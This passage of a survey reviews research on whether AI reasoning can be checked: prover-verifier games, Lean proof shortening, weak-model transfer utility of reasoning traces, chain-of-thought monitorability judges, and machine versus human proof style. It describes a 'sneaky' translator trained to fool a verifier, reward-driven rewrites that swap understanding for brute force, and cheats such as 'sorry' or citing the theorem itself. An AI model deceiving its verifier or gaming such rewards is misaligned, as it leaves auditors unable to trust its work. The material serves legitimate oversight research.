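Kim and Lee used the same models and grade-school problems as in their re-run of the ordinary game. The solver and the translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat. They set aside 8,000 problems for training the verifier and another 8,000 for the solver and translator. After eight rounds, they tested the system on 1,024 new problems. The table adds the result to the three accuracies already given.

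| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing about two answers out of 1,024. Keeping the accuracy mostly required copying a number, because in the faithful role the translator receives the solver's final answer in its instructions and is told to end with it. It is harder to determine whether the text above that number became easier to check.

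The evidence on that question is thin. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier probably became more robust. Kim and Lee also observe that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. But they ran no tests with people, and both starting models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. A preliminary run with an even smaller verifier, of half a billion parameters, brought only limited improvement in legibility.

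One of the paper's samples shows what can go wrong. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The trained solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. The untrained translator keeps both calculations, at length. After eight rounds, the faithful translation lists 42 books borrowed yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round contains the same two steps but answers 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

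Kim and Lee present the shorter version as an improvement because it gets straight to the point. This is only one sample, and the sum is easy to do in one's head. But the reward doesn't check whether a translation keeps the solver's reasoning, though the instructions ask for it. "Faithful" means only that the final answer is the same, and a program judges whether a translation is correct by that answer alone.

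How much this matters depends on why someone is reading. If the translation is a complete argument, a reader can check it without knowing how the solver found the answer, just as mathematicians can check a published proof that leaves out the failed attempts. But an auditor who wants to know whether the solver took a shortcut that will fail on the next problem learns little from the translation.

### Shortening proofs in Lean

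A model that rewrites Lean proofs has a much better checker, the Lean kernel, which accepts or rejects each rewrite. Training therefore needs neither a second model as a verifier nor a sneaky role. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten proofs written by other AI systems. Those systems are rewarded only for getting proofs accepted, and their proofs can be very long. Seed-Prover's solution to the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad takes 4,357 lines of Lean and has 16 times as many characters as the proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

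Few examples existed of long proofs paired with shorter ones, so Gu and colleagues had the model make its own. They started from 145,000 machine-written proofs. In each round of training, the model proposed four shorter versions of every proof and Lean discarded the invalid ones. The model then trained on the shortest valid version wherever it saved at least a fifth of the length. After two such rounds, the researchers either ran a third or switched to reinforcement learning. The reward for turning a proof x into a proof y was:

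```
R(x, y) = (|x| − |y|) / |x|    if y is valid and |y| ≤ |x|
R(x, y) = 0                    otherwise
```

Here |x| is the number of tokens in x, excluding comments. Tokens are roughly the words and symbols of Lean code. A valid cut from 1,000 tokens to 400 scores 0.6, and a cut to 10 tokens that Lean rejects scores 0.

Reinforcement learning worked better when the model had one attempt per proof. It shortened proofs from miniF2F, a set of competition problems, by 64% on average, against 49% for the model given a third ordinary round of training. With 32 attempts per proof, the third-round model did better, because reinforcement learning had made the other model's attempts more alike. The largest cuts came from shortening the same proof repeatedly. In each pass, the third-round model wrote at least 64 candidates, and Gu and colleagues kept the shortest valid one as the starting point for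 the next pass. After eight passes, the average cut was 87.9% on miniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench, which draws on a university competition.

Long proofs shrank less than short ones. The average length on PutnamBench fell from 1,468 tokens to 811, so the total text fell by only 45%. Four of Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs shrank by between 44% and 54%, and the longest still had 20,506 tokens.

Later systems have shortened proofs further. *Lean Refactor* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gave a general-purpose model, without further training, access to 9,237 written strategies for simplifying proofs. It shortened the same sets of proofs by 88% and 70%. On proofs from four research projects, mostly written by people, the reductions were between 20% and 34%.

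### Whether readers benefit

Shortening a proof can help the reader. One Putnam problem asks for a proof that 22/7 − π equals a certain integral. ProofOptimizer cut a machine proof of this from 1,097 tokens to 76. The short version states the main idea near the top, which is that polynomial division turns the integrand into simple terms. Lean's built-in procedures then do the routine work. A mathematician would recognise this argument but would have had to search for it in the original.

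The same reward also favours less helpful changes. Gu and colleagues found that the model sometimes replaced a quick method with a shorter command that checks every case by brute force. They noticed because the new proofs took longer to check, but readers also learn less from brute force about why a theorem is true. Lu and colleagues found that when their system optimised only for shorter proofs, the time to check a miniF2F proof doubled on average, mainly because a few proofs became far slower.

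This research usually aims to help readers but rarely tests its results on them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) sums up the shared aim as "a shorter proof, a faster check, a better prover." Gu and colleagues tested the last two. At least 28% of their shortened proofs ran at least 1.5 times as fast as the originals, and a prover trained on shortened proofs scored about 2% higher on miniF2F. Lu and colleagues infer better readability because 42% to 67% of their rewrites rely on fewer other results, but this is indirect evidence at best.

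Some researchers have tried to reward structure as well as length. *ImProver* (Ahuja, Avigad and colleagues, 2025) prompted a language model to rewrite proofs for different purposes. Its trained successor, *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026), can optimize for fewer commands, fewer named dependencies or more separate subproofs. The average gains on research-level proofs were small, with about a third of a command removed per proof and one extra subproof for every seven theorems.

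The subproof count also shows how hard it is to score readability. In one example, the model expands a proof that cites a single lemma and leaves the rest to an automatic procedure into two separately stated parts. This raises the score, but I doubt that every reader would prefer the expanded version. Ahuja and colleagues call their measures proxies and say they did not study what the people who maintain proof libraries prefer.

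The Lean Refactor Arena, a competition in November 2026, shows what developers currently optimise. Its score averages the percentage reduction in proof length, the percentage reduction in checking work, and the percentage of required Lean versions that accept the proof. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) describes the winning entry in the open-source track, which scored 82.18 out of 100. After a language model had done most of the work, a fixed program tried further small cuts, including deleting or merging intermediate claims. Even when such a claim is logically unnecessary, it may show a reader where the argument is going. The score ignores comments, so writing useful ones does not raise it.

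*Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu et al., 2026) argues that rewarding shorter proofs encourages compression for its own sake. Its system, which uses prompted models and no new training, looks for parts of a proof that could become general lemmas. In one case it replaced a long argument built by hand with a general lemma and a theorem from Lean's library, cutting 86 lines to 52. An AI judge rated the readability of its rewrites at 4.18 on 96 Putnam problems, against 3.67 for a simpler system. People also reviewed the rewrites of 28 problems and agreed with the judge about which system had done better in 75% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This review is the closest any of these projects came to a test with readers, but it collected opinions about readability and did not measure whether anyone understood a proof faster or better.

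### What a rewrite can get wrong

If a rewritten Lean proof is missing a necessary step or contains a false one, the kernel rejects it. The rewriting system still has to rule out some cheats. Milikic and colleagues use a separate program to confirm that the theorem's statement is unchanged and that the proof cannot cite an existing copy of the theorem. According to *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices* (2026), the Arena also rejects proofs that contain commands such as `sorry`, which marks a gap, and `axiom`, which adds an assumption. With these precautions, anyone who trusted the long proof can trust the short one without reading either.

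Prose has no equivalent. A missing addition or an invented step gets through whenever the verifier, a model that makes mistakes, fails to notice it. To rule out such errors, a person has to read the translation and perhaps compare it with the original, which was rewritten because it was too hard to read.

Even Lean checks only that each step is valid and the conclusion follows, not that a rewritten proof keeps the original idea. A brute-force rewrite of an elegant proof passes every check. People still have to judge whether two proofs make the same argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) presents a method for translating Euclid's proofs into Lean step by step. For the study, 14 reviewers who knew both Lean and geometry rated how closely the formal proofs followed the textbook. The new proofs averaged 4.52 and an earlier set averaged 3.68, although Lean accepts both kinds.

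Most readers will also want prose at some point. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' written proofs by translating them into Lean. After a five-minute introduction to the language, 20 of 23 students said they needed nothing further from the Lean code. The other three found the comments useful. One learned from a comment that Lean had accepted a step for the trivial reason that both sides were zero, not for the reason the student had in mind. A rewriting system that optimizes only for length could remove such a comment.

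If a proof were found and shortened in Lean and then translated into prose, Lean would therefore not check the translation. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes an interface that attaches details from a Lean proof to a written one, using language models to translate between them. It warns that a mistranslation could show readers incorrect mathematics, and that the formal proof behind it "may lend such errors unwarranted credibility". For course materials, it suggests that teaching staff spot-check the most important proofs before students see them.

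## Tests of whether weaker readers can use a model's reasoning

Few of the projects that rewrite solutions and proofs have tested what readers can do with the rewritten versions. Researchers have tested this more directly on *reasoning traces*, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A trace is often the fullest account of a solution that an auditor can get.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ran the largest test, in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models on mathematics problems (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic problems from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). They then gave parts of the correct traces to much smaller models and recorded whether those models could finish the solutions.

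### How transfer utility works

*Transfer utility* measures how far an incomplete trace helps a weak model reach the right answer.

1. A strong model solves a problem. The researchers keep the trace only if the final answer is correct.
2. They cut the trace after every third sentence, which gives a series of longer and longer openings. The last one is the whole trace.
3. A weak model receives the problem and one opening, laid out as the start of its own response, and continues from there. If it gives no answer, a further prompt forces one.
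4. The researchers sort the openings into bins according to how much of the trace they contain: up to 2%, 2% to 4%, and so on.
5. They work out how often the weak model succeeded in each bin, then average over the bins.

```
c(b) = share of openings in bin b from which
       the weak model reaches the right answer

transfer utility = average of c(b) over all bins
```

The result is the area under a curve that plots the weak model's success against the share of the trace it has seen. The main weak models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion). Without help, each solved about a fifth of the mathematics problems.

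Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are not multiples of 3. Two strong models each get 3,367 in four sentences, and a weak model tries to finish the solution after every sentence.

| Share seen | Trace A | Weak model | Trace B | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Add all the numbers, then subtract the multiples of 3. | Wrong | The numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. | Wrong |
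| 50% | Both sums are arithmetic series. | Wrong | The multiples of 3 add up to 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 33) = 3 × 561. | Right |
| 75% | The usual formula gives each of them. | Wrong | That is 1,683. | Right |
| 100% | The answer is 3,367. | Right | 5,050 − 1,683 = 3,367. | Right |

Trace A has a transfer utility of 1/4 and trace B has one of 3/4. Every sentence of trace A is clear and true, and a mathematician might prefer it. But a reader who cannot apply the formula reliably gets no use from trace A until its last line.

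A second measure describes how evenly the help is spread. For each of a model's traces, Roytburg and colleagues find the earliest opening from which the weak model succeeds. They sort these first successes into bins and calculate the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of spread:

```
H = − sum over bins of p(b) · log₂ p(b)

p(b) = share of first successes that fall in bin b
```

With four bins, a model whose first successes on four traces came at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum. The entropy would be 0 if all four came at 100%, but also if all four came at 25%, which would be much better for the reader. The second measure is therefore hard to interpret alone. It also falls as traces get longer, with a correlation of −0.91. Part of that correlation may be an artefact, because a longer trace has more cut points and so gives a weak model more chances to guess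 correctly early on.

### Accurate models and terse models

Across the 36 combinations of model and problem set, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exactly reversed and 0 would mean they were unrelated. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest average accuracy, 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 on transfer utility. The table gives results for some of the models on mathematics, and its last column leaves out openings in which the trace had already stated its answer.

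| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Transfer utility | Without stated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% | 29.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 610 | 40.1% | 37.6% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 57.7% | 58.0% |

Trace length predicted usefulness to weaker readers better than accuracy did, with a correlation of +0.68, probably because terse models leave out steps that they don't need but a weak reader can't fill in. Length does not explain everything, though. On the logic problems, Gemma-3-12B's traces were slightly more useful than GPT-OSS-120B's, even though they averaged 708 tokens to GPT-OSS-120B's 2,544.

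Kimi-K2-Thinking is an exception to the main result. It ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, so an accurate model can evidently write traces that weak readers can use. But part of its lead comes from stating the answer early. Without the openings that contain an answer, it drops from first to sixth on mathematics, from second to ninth on science and from first to fourth on logic. OpenReasoning-32B then leads on all three sets, and GPT-OSS-120B stays near the bottom. The evidence for the finding about terse traces is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exception.

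The −0.39 figure is less certain than its published range of −0.42 to −0.36 suggests. Roytburg and colleagues obtained that range by resampling traces from the same 12 models, so a different set of models could give a different figure. They also limited each response to 8,192 tokens. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on the science questions, so it probably reached the limit on many of them, which may help explain its accuracy of 29%. Such a limit lowers the scores of the models that write the longest responses and could make accuracy and usefulness look more opposed than they are.

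Ordinary training is unlikely to correct the problem by itself. Developers often guide training with reward models, which score the quality of a response. Roytburg and colleagues tested three reward models on problems that all 12 models had solved and found almost no relation between the reward scores and transfer utility.

### Whether useful traces are easier to check

An auditor has to judge a trace rather than finish it, so Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models for a yes-or-no answer on whether whole traces were fully correct. Some of the wrong traces occurred naturally, on problems that most of the strong models had failed. Others came from a larger model that inserted an error into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

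On mathematics, transfer utility predicted Phi-3-Mini's success as a checker well. Its correlation with precision, the share of flagged traces that really were wrong, was about 0.9 for both kinds of error. It also predicted recall, the share of wrong traces that the checker flagged, but less strongly. The relationship was weaker on logic. With inserted errors, more useful traces led to fewer false alarms, but the checker caught no more of the errors. On science, there was no relationship after the researchers controlled for length.

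The individual results vary a great deal. The next table gives the share of naturally wrong traces that Phi-3-Mini caught.

| Model that wrote the trace | Mathematics | Logic | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 73% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 94% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 85% | 94% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35% | 91% | 25% |

Phi-3-Mini missed nearly two-thirds of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong mathematics, as low transfer utility should predict. But it also missed all of Kimi's wrong science traces, even though Kimi's correct ones were among the most useful. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a reader can recheck arithmetic or logic from the text, but not a scientific fact it doesn't know. The weak checkers did little better than chance on science, whichever model wrote the trace.

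The checker's ability mattered on mathematics too. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than chance at judging traces with inserted errors, and it caught fewer errors in traces with higher transfer utility. These comparisons included only 11 models, so even the strong correlations are rough estimates. They also don't show that training a model for higher transfer utility would make its work easier to check.

Transfer utility also covers only correct traces, but an auditor doesn't know in advance which traces are correct. In a separate test, the researchers gave weak models openings from wrong traces. Their success rate fell by 33 percentage points on average, so the wrong traces misled them. The ranking of the strong models stayed broadly the same, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.81. Weak models were more likely to recover from a wrong trace if the correct traces from the same strong model were easy to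 continue.

### Judges and ratings

A cheaper method is to ask a capable model whether a trace is readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) provides instructions for an AI judge that gives each trace separate scores from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. The judge does not deduct points for wordiness or wrong turns.

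Emmons and colleagues checked the method by damaging good traces. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense lowered the legibility score, and deleting steps lowered the coverage score. They then applied the method to correct answers from five models on hard problems. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% and 98.1%. Weak models get little help from GPT-OSS-120B's traces despite its high scores.

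The two results are compatible. The judge's scores assume a reader with the expertise of someone who would ask a graduate-level question, and such a reader can fill in a step that Phi-3-Mini cannot. Scores this close to the maximum also make it hard to tell models apart.

The rubric can still detect when a single model's reasoning gets worse. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason in fewer tokens and combined the two scores into one. On a hard subset of the science questions, the average combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 training steps and to 3.48 after 200. This is better evidence about brevity than a comparison between different models, because the researchers changed the length themselves. They then rewarded the compressed model for reasoning that made its own output easier to predict. That recovered 56% of the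 lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens, so some of the damage came from how the model shortened its reasoning, not just from the shorter length.

Tests that use AI judges can also overstate how illegible a model's reasoning is. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose had GPT-4o grade traces for illegibility and reported an average of 4.30 for DeepSeek-R1, where higher is worse. A fifth of the traces scored 7 or more, and some were complete gibberish. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code and questions but had a different company run the model. The average fell to 2.28, no trace scored above 5, and the model answered more questions correctly. The first company had probably set the model up badly. Jose replied that the criticism was convincing and that the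 paper did not support some of its claims. Jose also mentioned feedback that the judge had marked down some text that was legible but hard to follow.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* notes, however, that OpenAI models have produced illegible traces, and it describes how hard they are to reproduce in open models. Most companies with closed models do not release full traces, so Roytburg and colleagues could not include those models. Their ranking may therefore miss the cases that matter most.

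*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of text for questions about which facts in a passage were true at the same time: DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short traces that a program had built from the relevant facts. Twenty-five people rated each kind. R1's traces scored 3.46 out of 5 on whether people could follow every step without confusion, while the program's traces scored 4.84. But when the researchers trained four small models on the different kinds of text, R1's traces gave the best accuracy in three of them, and the program's traces did worse than the summaries and explanations.

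DeepSeek-R1 appears in all of these studies, though possibly in different versions.

| Study | Test | Result for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Weak models continue from part of a trace | Third of 12 on every problem set |
| Emmons and colleagues | An AI judge scores whether the user could follow | 99% |
| Jose, and the repeat | An AI judge scores illegibility | 4.30, then 2.28 |
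| Bhambri and colleagues | People rate how easy a trace is to follow | Lowest of four kinds of text |

A long trace that spells out every step can score well with a judge that ignores wordiness and help a small model continue the reasoning, but it can also tire a human reader. The studies also differ in their comparisons, since Bhambri and colleagues compared R1's traces with tidier accounts of the same answers, while the study of transfer utility compared them with other models' traces.

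### From small models to people

Roytburg and colleagues used only language models as readers, not people. Their ranking of the 12 models changed little with the choice of weak reader, and even Llama-3.3-70B, a far stronger model, gave a similar order. But language models don't get bored and can take in thousands of tokens at once, whereas OpenAI's human contractors made more errors as solutions grew longer.

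In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found limited evidence that people prefer the reasoning traces that lead models to agree with one another. They removed the stated answers from traces and gave the rest to five models, on problems that ask for a clinical value from a patient's notes. Sharing a trace raised the models' rate of agreement from 25% to as much as 66%, though they sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Fifteen researchers in computing and healthcare then rated traces from four sources and preferred those that had produced more agreement. Four sources are very few, and the raters did not have to use the traces for a task. They also rated GPT-OSS-20B's traces as much less clear than DAPO-Qwen-32B's, although both sets led other models to about the same accuracy.

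Readers' opinions of a model's reasoning are a poor measure of how well they can use it to judge answers. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model divide its solutions to grade-school problems into self-contained steps, each repeating the information a reader needs to check it. These solutions were about three times as long as ordinary ones. The 37 people who read them gave higher ratings for usefulness and ease of use than the 43 who read ordinary solutions, but they judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 68% for the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the clearer structure.

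Changing the layout of a model's reasoning may make it easier to check where adding text doesn't, without any change to how the model reasons. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 people the same kind of reasoning in different formats, and most of the examples contained one deliberate error. Readers of plain text detected 73.5% of errors. Readers of an interactive graph, which linked each quantity to the ones it came from, detected 85.6% and took about seven seconds less per problem.

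Even readers who can use a trace may not know how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps in a trace influenced later ones, then asked people to identify them. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in identifying the steps that affect a model's chance of success. The text gave reasonable clues to those steps when the final answer was wrong, but hardly any when it was right.

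## Measuring how machine proofs differ from human ones

Researchers can also compare machine proofs directly with human ones and count the differences. Two large studies from autumn 2026 did this, one with proofs in ordinary prose and the other with proofs in Lean. Both found consistent differences, and the Lean study gives some idea of how much shorter the machine proofs could be.

### Proving Euclid again

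Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory. Their human baseline was Thomas Heath's English translation, which comes with a record of what each proof cites. A model received one proposition at a time, with a list of everything it could cite: the postulates, the common notions (general axioms about equality), the definitions and all earlier propositions. Without seeing Heath's proof, it had to write its own step by step and list everything it used. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

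Nearly all the proofs were correct. An AI judge checked them, and two team members reviewed every error it flagged in Opus's proofs. About 2% of Opus's proofs were wrong, and Opus replaced them with correct ones. The judge found no errors in the other two models' proofs.

To compare two proofs of a proposition, Li and colleagues divided the number of items that both proofs cite by the number that at least one of them cites. This is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of citations, A and B:

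```
J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

Suppose a human proof cites two earlier theorems, and a machine proof cites the same two plus three definitions. The proofs share two of the five items cited, so their similarity is 0.4. The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

The average similarity was about 0.37 between Opus's proofs and Heath's, and about 0.68 between one Opus run and another. Opus therefore departs from Heath in much the same way each time. This is to be expected from three runs of a single model, but Li and colleagues report that proofs by different models were also generally closer to each other than to Heath's. The study includes only one human author's proofs, so it can't show how much two mathematicians would differ.

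Two proofs can have a low similarity and still use the same argument. In about 68% of Opus's proofs, the judge found the same line of argument as in Heath's, with citations at a different level of detail. About 27% took a different route, and under 5% had exactly the same citations.

### Building from the ground up

Definitions, postulates and common notions made up about 40% of Opus's citations, compared with 13% of Heath's. Part of this gap is probably because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath omits many obvious citations. But Opus also cited earlier theorems than Heath did. Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". Where a person would cite an established theorem, the model tends to cite the material used to prove it. In the proofs that took a different route from Heath's, 47% of the items that only Opus cited were ones Heath's proof used indirectly.

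The human and machine proofs of Proposition 18 of Book V share no citations. In modern notation, the proposition says that if a/b = c/d, then (a + b)/b = (c + d)/d. Euclid assumes that the conclusion is false and uses three earlier theorems about ratios to derive a contradiction. The machine proof uses Euclid's definition of equal ratios. By that definition, a/b equals c/d if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, comparing ma with nb gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing mc with nd.

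One proof from the definition compares m(a + b) with nb for any m and n. If n is greater than m, subtracting mb from both sides leaves ma to compare with (n − m)b. Because a/b = c/d, comparing mc with (n − m)d gives the same result, and adding md back to both sides turns this into the comparison of m(c + d) with nd. If n is not greater than m, m(a + b) is greater than nb and m(c + d) is greater than nd. The two comparisons agree in every case, so the ratios are equal.

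A reader who knows the three theorems may find Euclid's version quicker. But the direct version is not obviously worse for an auditor, since it relies only on the definition. It also avoids Euclid's assumption that a magnitude with the required ratio always exists, which commentators have long criticised.

Heath's proofs average 314 words, GPT-6 Astra's 375, Opus's 568 and Fable's 702. Working from foundations doesn't explain the differences between models, although it can add steps. GPT-6 Astra relied on foundations the most but wrote the shortest machine proofs. A short proof can also be less familiar than a long one. GPT-6 Astra took a different route from Heath for 35% of the propositions, while Fable, which wrote the longest proofs, did so for only 7%.

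Opus took a different route more often on harder propositions, from 10% of those where Heath's proof is shortest to 69% of those where it is longest. Li and colleagues suggest that a simple proposition leaves little choice, while a complex one can have several good proofs because hundreds of earlier results are available. GPT-6 Astra showed the same trend, but Fable took too few different routes to show a clear pattern. The proofs that take auditors longest to check are therefore also the least likely to follow a route they know.

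When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems, its citations barely changed. Giving it a table of theorem statements from earlier books brought its citations slightly closer to Heath's. They suggest that a model treats everything on the list as equally citable, whereas mathematicians prove theorems partly to save themselves work later. Training might change this, but they did not try it.

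Li and colleagues expect proofs that repeatedly cite distant results to be harder to read, but they did not time or test any readers. Euclid is also a special case, because the *Elements* is a closed system of 607 numbered statements and the models had probably seen its proofs many times in training. In research mathematics, authors choose what to cite from a vast literature.

### Padding in prose proofs

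Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) measured avoidable length more directly in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. They had a strong model shorten correct solutions to competition problems as much as possible without changing the argument, then compared the word counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. The originals often restated the goal, spelled out steps in great detail and repeated the result before giving the final answer. Accuracy evidently doesn't require this padding, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most concise of the 13 main models, solved 72% of the problems, compared with Gemini's 61%.

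Padding is hard to remove by asking for brevity. A mild request lowered accuracy by a median of 5.5 percentage points, and a stronger one by 10.9, because the models skipped steps that mattered or asserted them without proof. Extra text can help the reader. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) compares human and machine proofs of five problems. In one case, the machine proof was longer because it spelled out what the human author had left to the reader. In another, it was longer because the system had missed a shortcut.

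Petrov and colleagues also found that 24% of the correct machine solutions used an approach absent from the human solutions they had collected. In geometry, for example, models often used coordinates or trigonometry. This suggests that models take less common routes outside Euclid too, but it doesn't show that the approaches were new, because the collection was not exhaustive.

### How lemmas compress an argument

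*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) compares using lemmas to writing numbers. With only a symbol for one, writing a thousand takes a thousand marks, but with symbols for ten, a hundred and a thousand it takes one.

They measured the effect in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people have written and reviewed. A typical entry is about 50 to 120 tokens long, no matter how many layers of earlier results it builds on. If every citation were replaced with the full content of what it cites, down to Lean's basic vocabulary, an entry's length would roughly double with each layer. The longest entry would have about 10^104 terms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

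Intermediate claims do the same job inside a single proof. When a proof establishes a claim and then uses it, logicians call this a *cut*. A *cut-free* proof has no such claims, so it contains a claim's whole proof wherever the original uses the claim. Suppose a claim takes 20 steps to prove and the argument needs it five times. The cut-free version needs 100 steps for it, while the version with the cut needs 26 (20 to prove the claim, one to name it and five to cite it). But if the argument uses a claim only once, naming and citing it makes the proof slightly longer.

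In the 1930s, the logician Gerhard Gentzen showed that one can remove every cut, or use of a lemma, from a proof in standard logic, but the resulting proof can be enormous. The philosopher George Boolos later gave an example whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

### How well machine proofs use lemmas

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Safal Aryal compared each Lean proof with its own cut-free version to measure how much repetition the proof avoids. The advantage of this method is that the proofs need not be about the same theorem.

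A program removes every cut and looks for identical pieces that occur more than once. It then names each piece if doing so saves more than it costs. The result shows how much compression was available, and the *realised share* is the part that the author's own claims achieve:

```
author's compression   = log₂(S / A)
available compression  = log₂(S / G)
realised share         = sum of author's / sum of available

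S = size of the cut-free proof
A = size with only the author's space-saving claims
G = size after the program names repeated pieces
```

Suppose a cut-free proof has 400 steps. The author's useful claims reduce it to 200 steps, and the program's claims reduce it to 100. The author has achieved one of two possible halvings, so the realised share is 50%.

Aryal applied this to 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics and to several smaller collections, including one of sphere-packing proofs by an AI system called Gauss. The last column of the table gives the share of proofs that would be smaller without their intermediate claims.

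| Source | Realised share | Realised share, no automation | Larger with their claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing (Gauss) | 14% | 33% | 50% |

The "no automation" column leaves out proofs that call procedures such as `omega`. These procedures often generate repetitive proofs, and an author cannot name a piece inside a generated proof. OpenAI's proofs call such procedures five times as often as Mathlib's, which explains only part of the gap in realised share.

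Aryal compiled all the proofs with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib and left out those with fewer than ten steps. Longer proofs might be harder to organise, so the study also compared proofs of similar size, and Mathlib's proofs did better in every group from 30 steps up. Compiling with newer software introduced a bias, because a fifth of the sphere-packing theorems no longer worked, and long proofs were the most likely to fail.

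Mathlib is a demanding baseline because its contributors review and rewrite proofs before accepting them, and state lemmas generally so that others can use them. The human research projects are a fairer comparison, since their authors were also working towards particular results. Their proofs have a median of 29 steps, compared with 27 in OpenAI's library and 18.5 in Mathlib, and leave about as many assumptions unused as OpenAI's do. The human authors still used lemmas better, but this sample contains only 11 projects from two efforts.

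The gap in realised share overstates the difference. Aryal's averages imply that dropping wasteful claims and naming worthwhile repeats would shorten a typical OpenAI proof by about 10% and a typical Mathlib proof by about 2%. These figures describe the detailed proof that the kernel checks, not the text a person reads. Most of the extra length in OpenAI's proofs comes from automation, and a call to `omega` is one word in the source however long the proof it generates.

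The measure also misses the most useful lemmas because it counts only identical repeats, while a mathematician's lemma usually covers many different cases. In Mendelsohn's row-counting proof of the chessboard puzzle, one argument applies to all seven pairs of adjacent rows, but the program would not treat these applications as repeats because the rows differ. A better author might therefore save more than 10%.

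A smaller proof is also not necessarily easier to read. Even in Mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims are used only once, so they organise a proof without shortening it. The last column of the table shows how many proofs contain claims that make them larger. Aryal tested no readers either, so the column doesn't show how many proofs are harder to follow.

The proofs also differ in the kinds of steps they contain. Aryal reduced each step to a general form, such as combining two equations to get a third, and counted how often each form occurred. The mix of forms in OpenAI's proofs was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of it. Treating each automated proof as a single step reduced this to 3.7 times. The same change reduced the figure for the human research projects from 1.8 to 1.1, which is within the range of chance. The comparison did not control for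 subject matter, which may account for some of OpenAI's remaining difference.

### Reuse across a library

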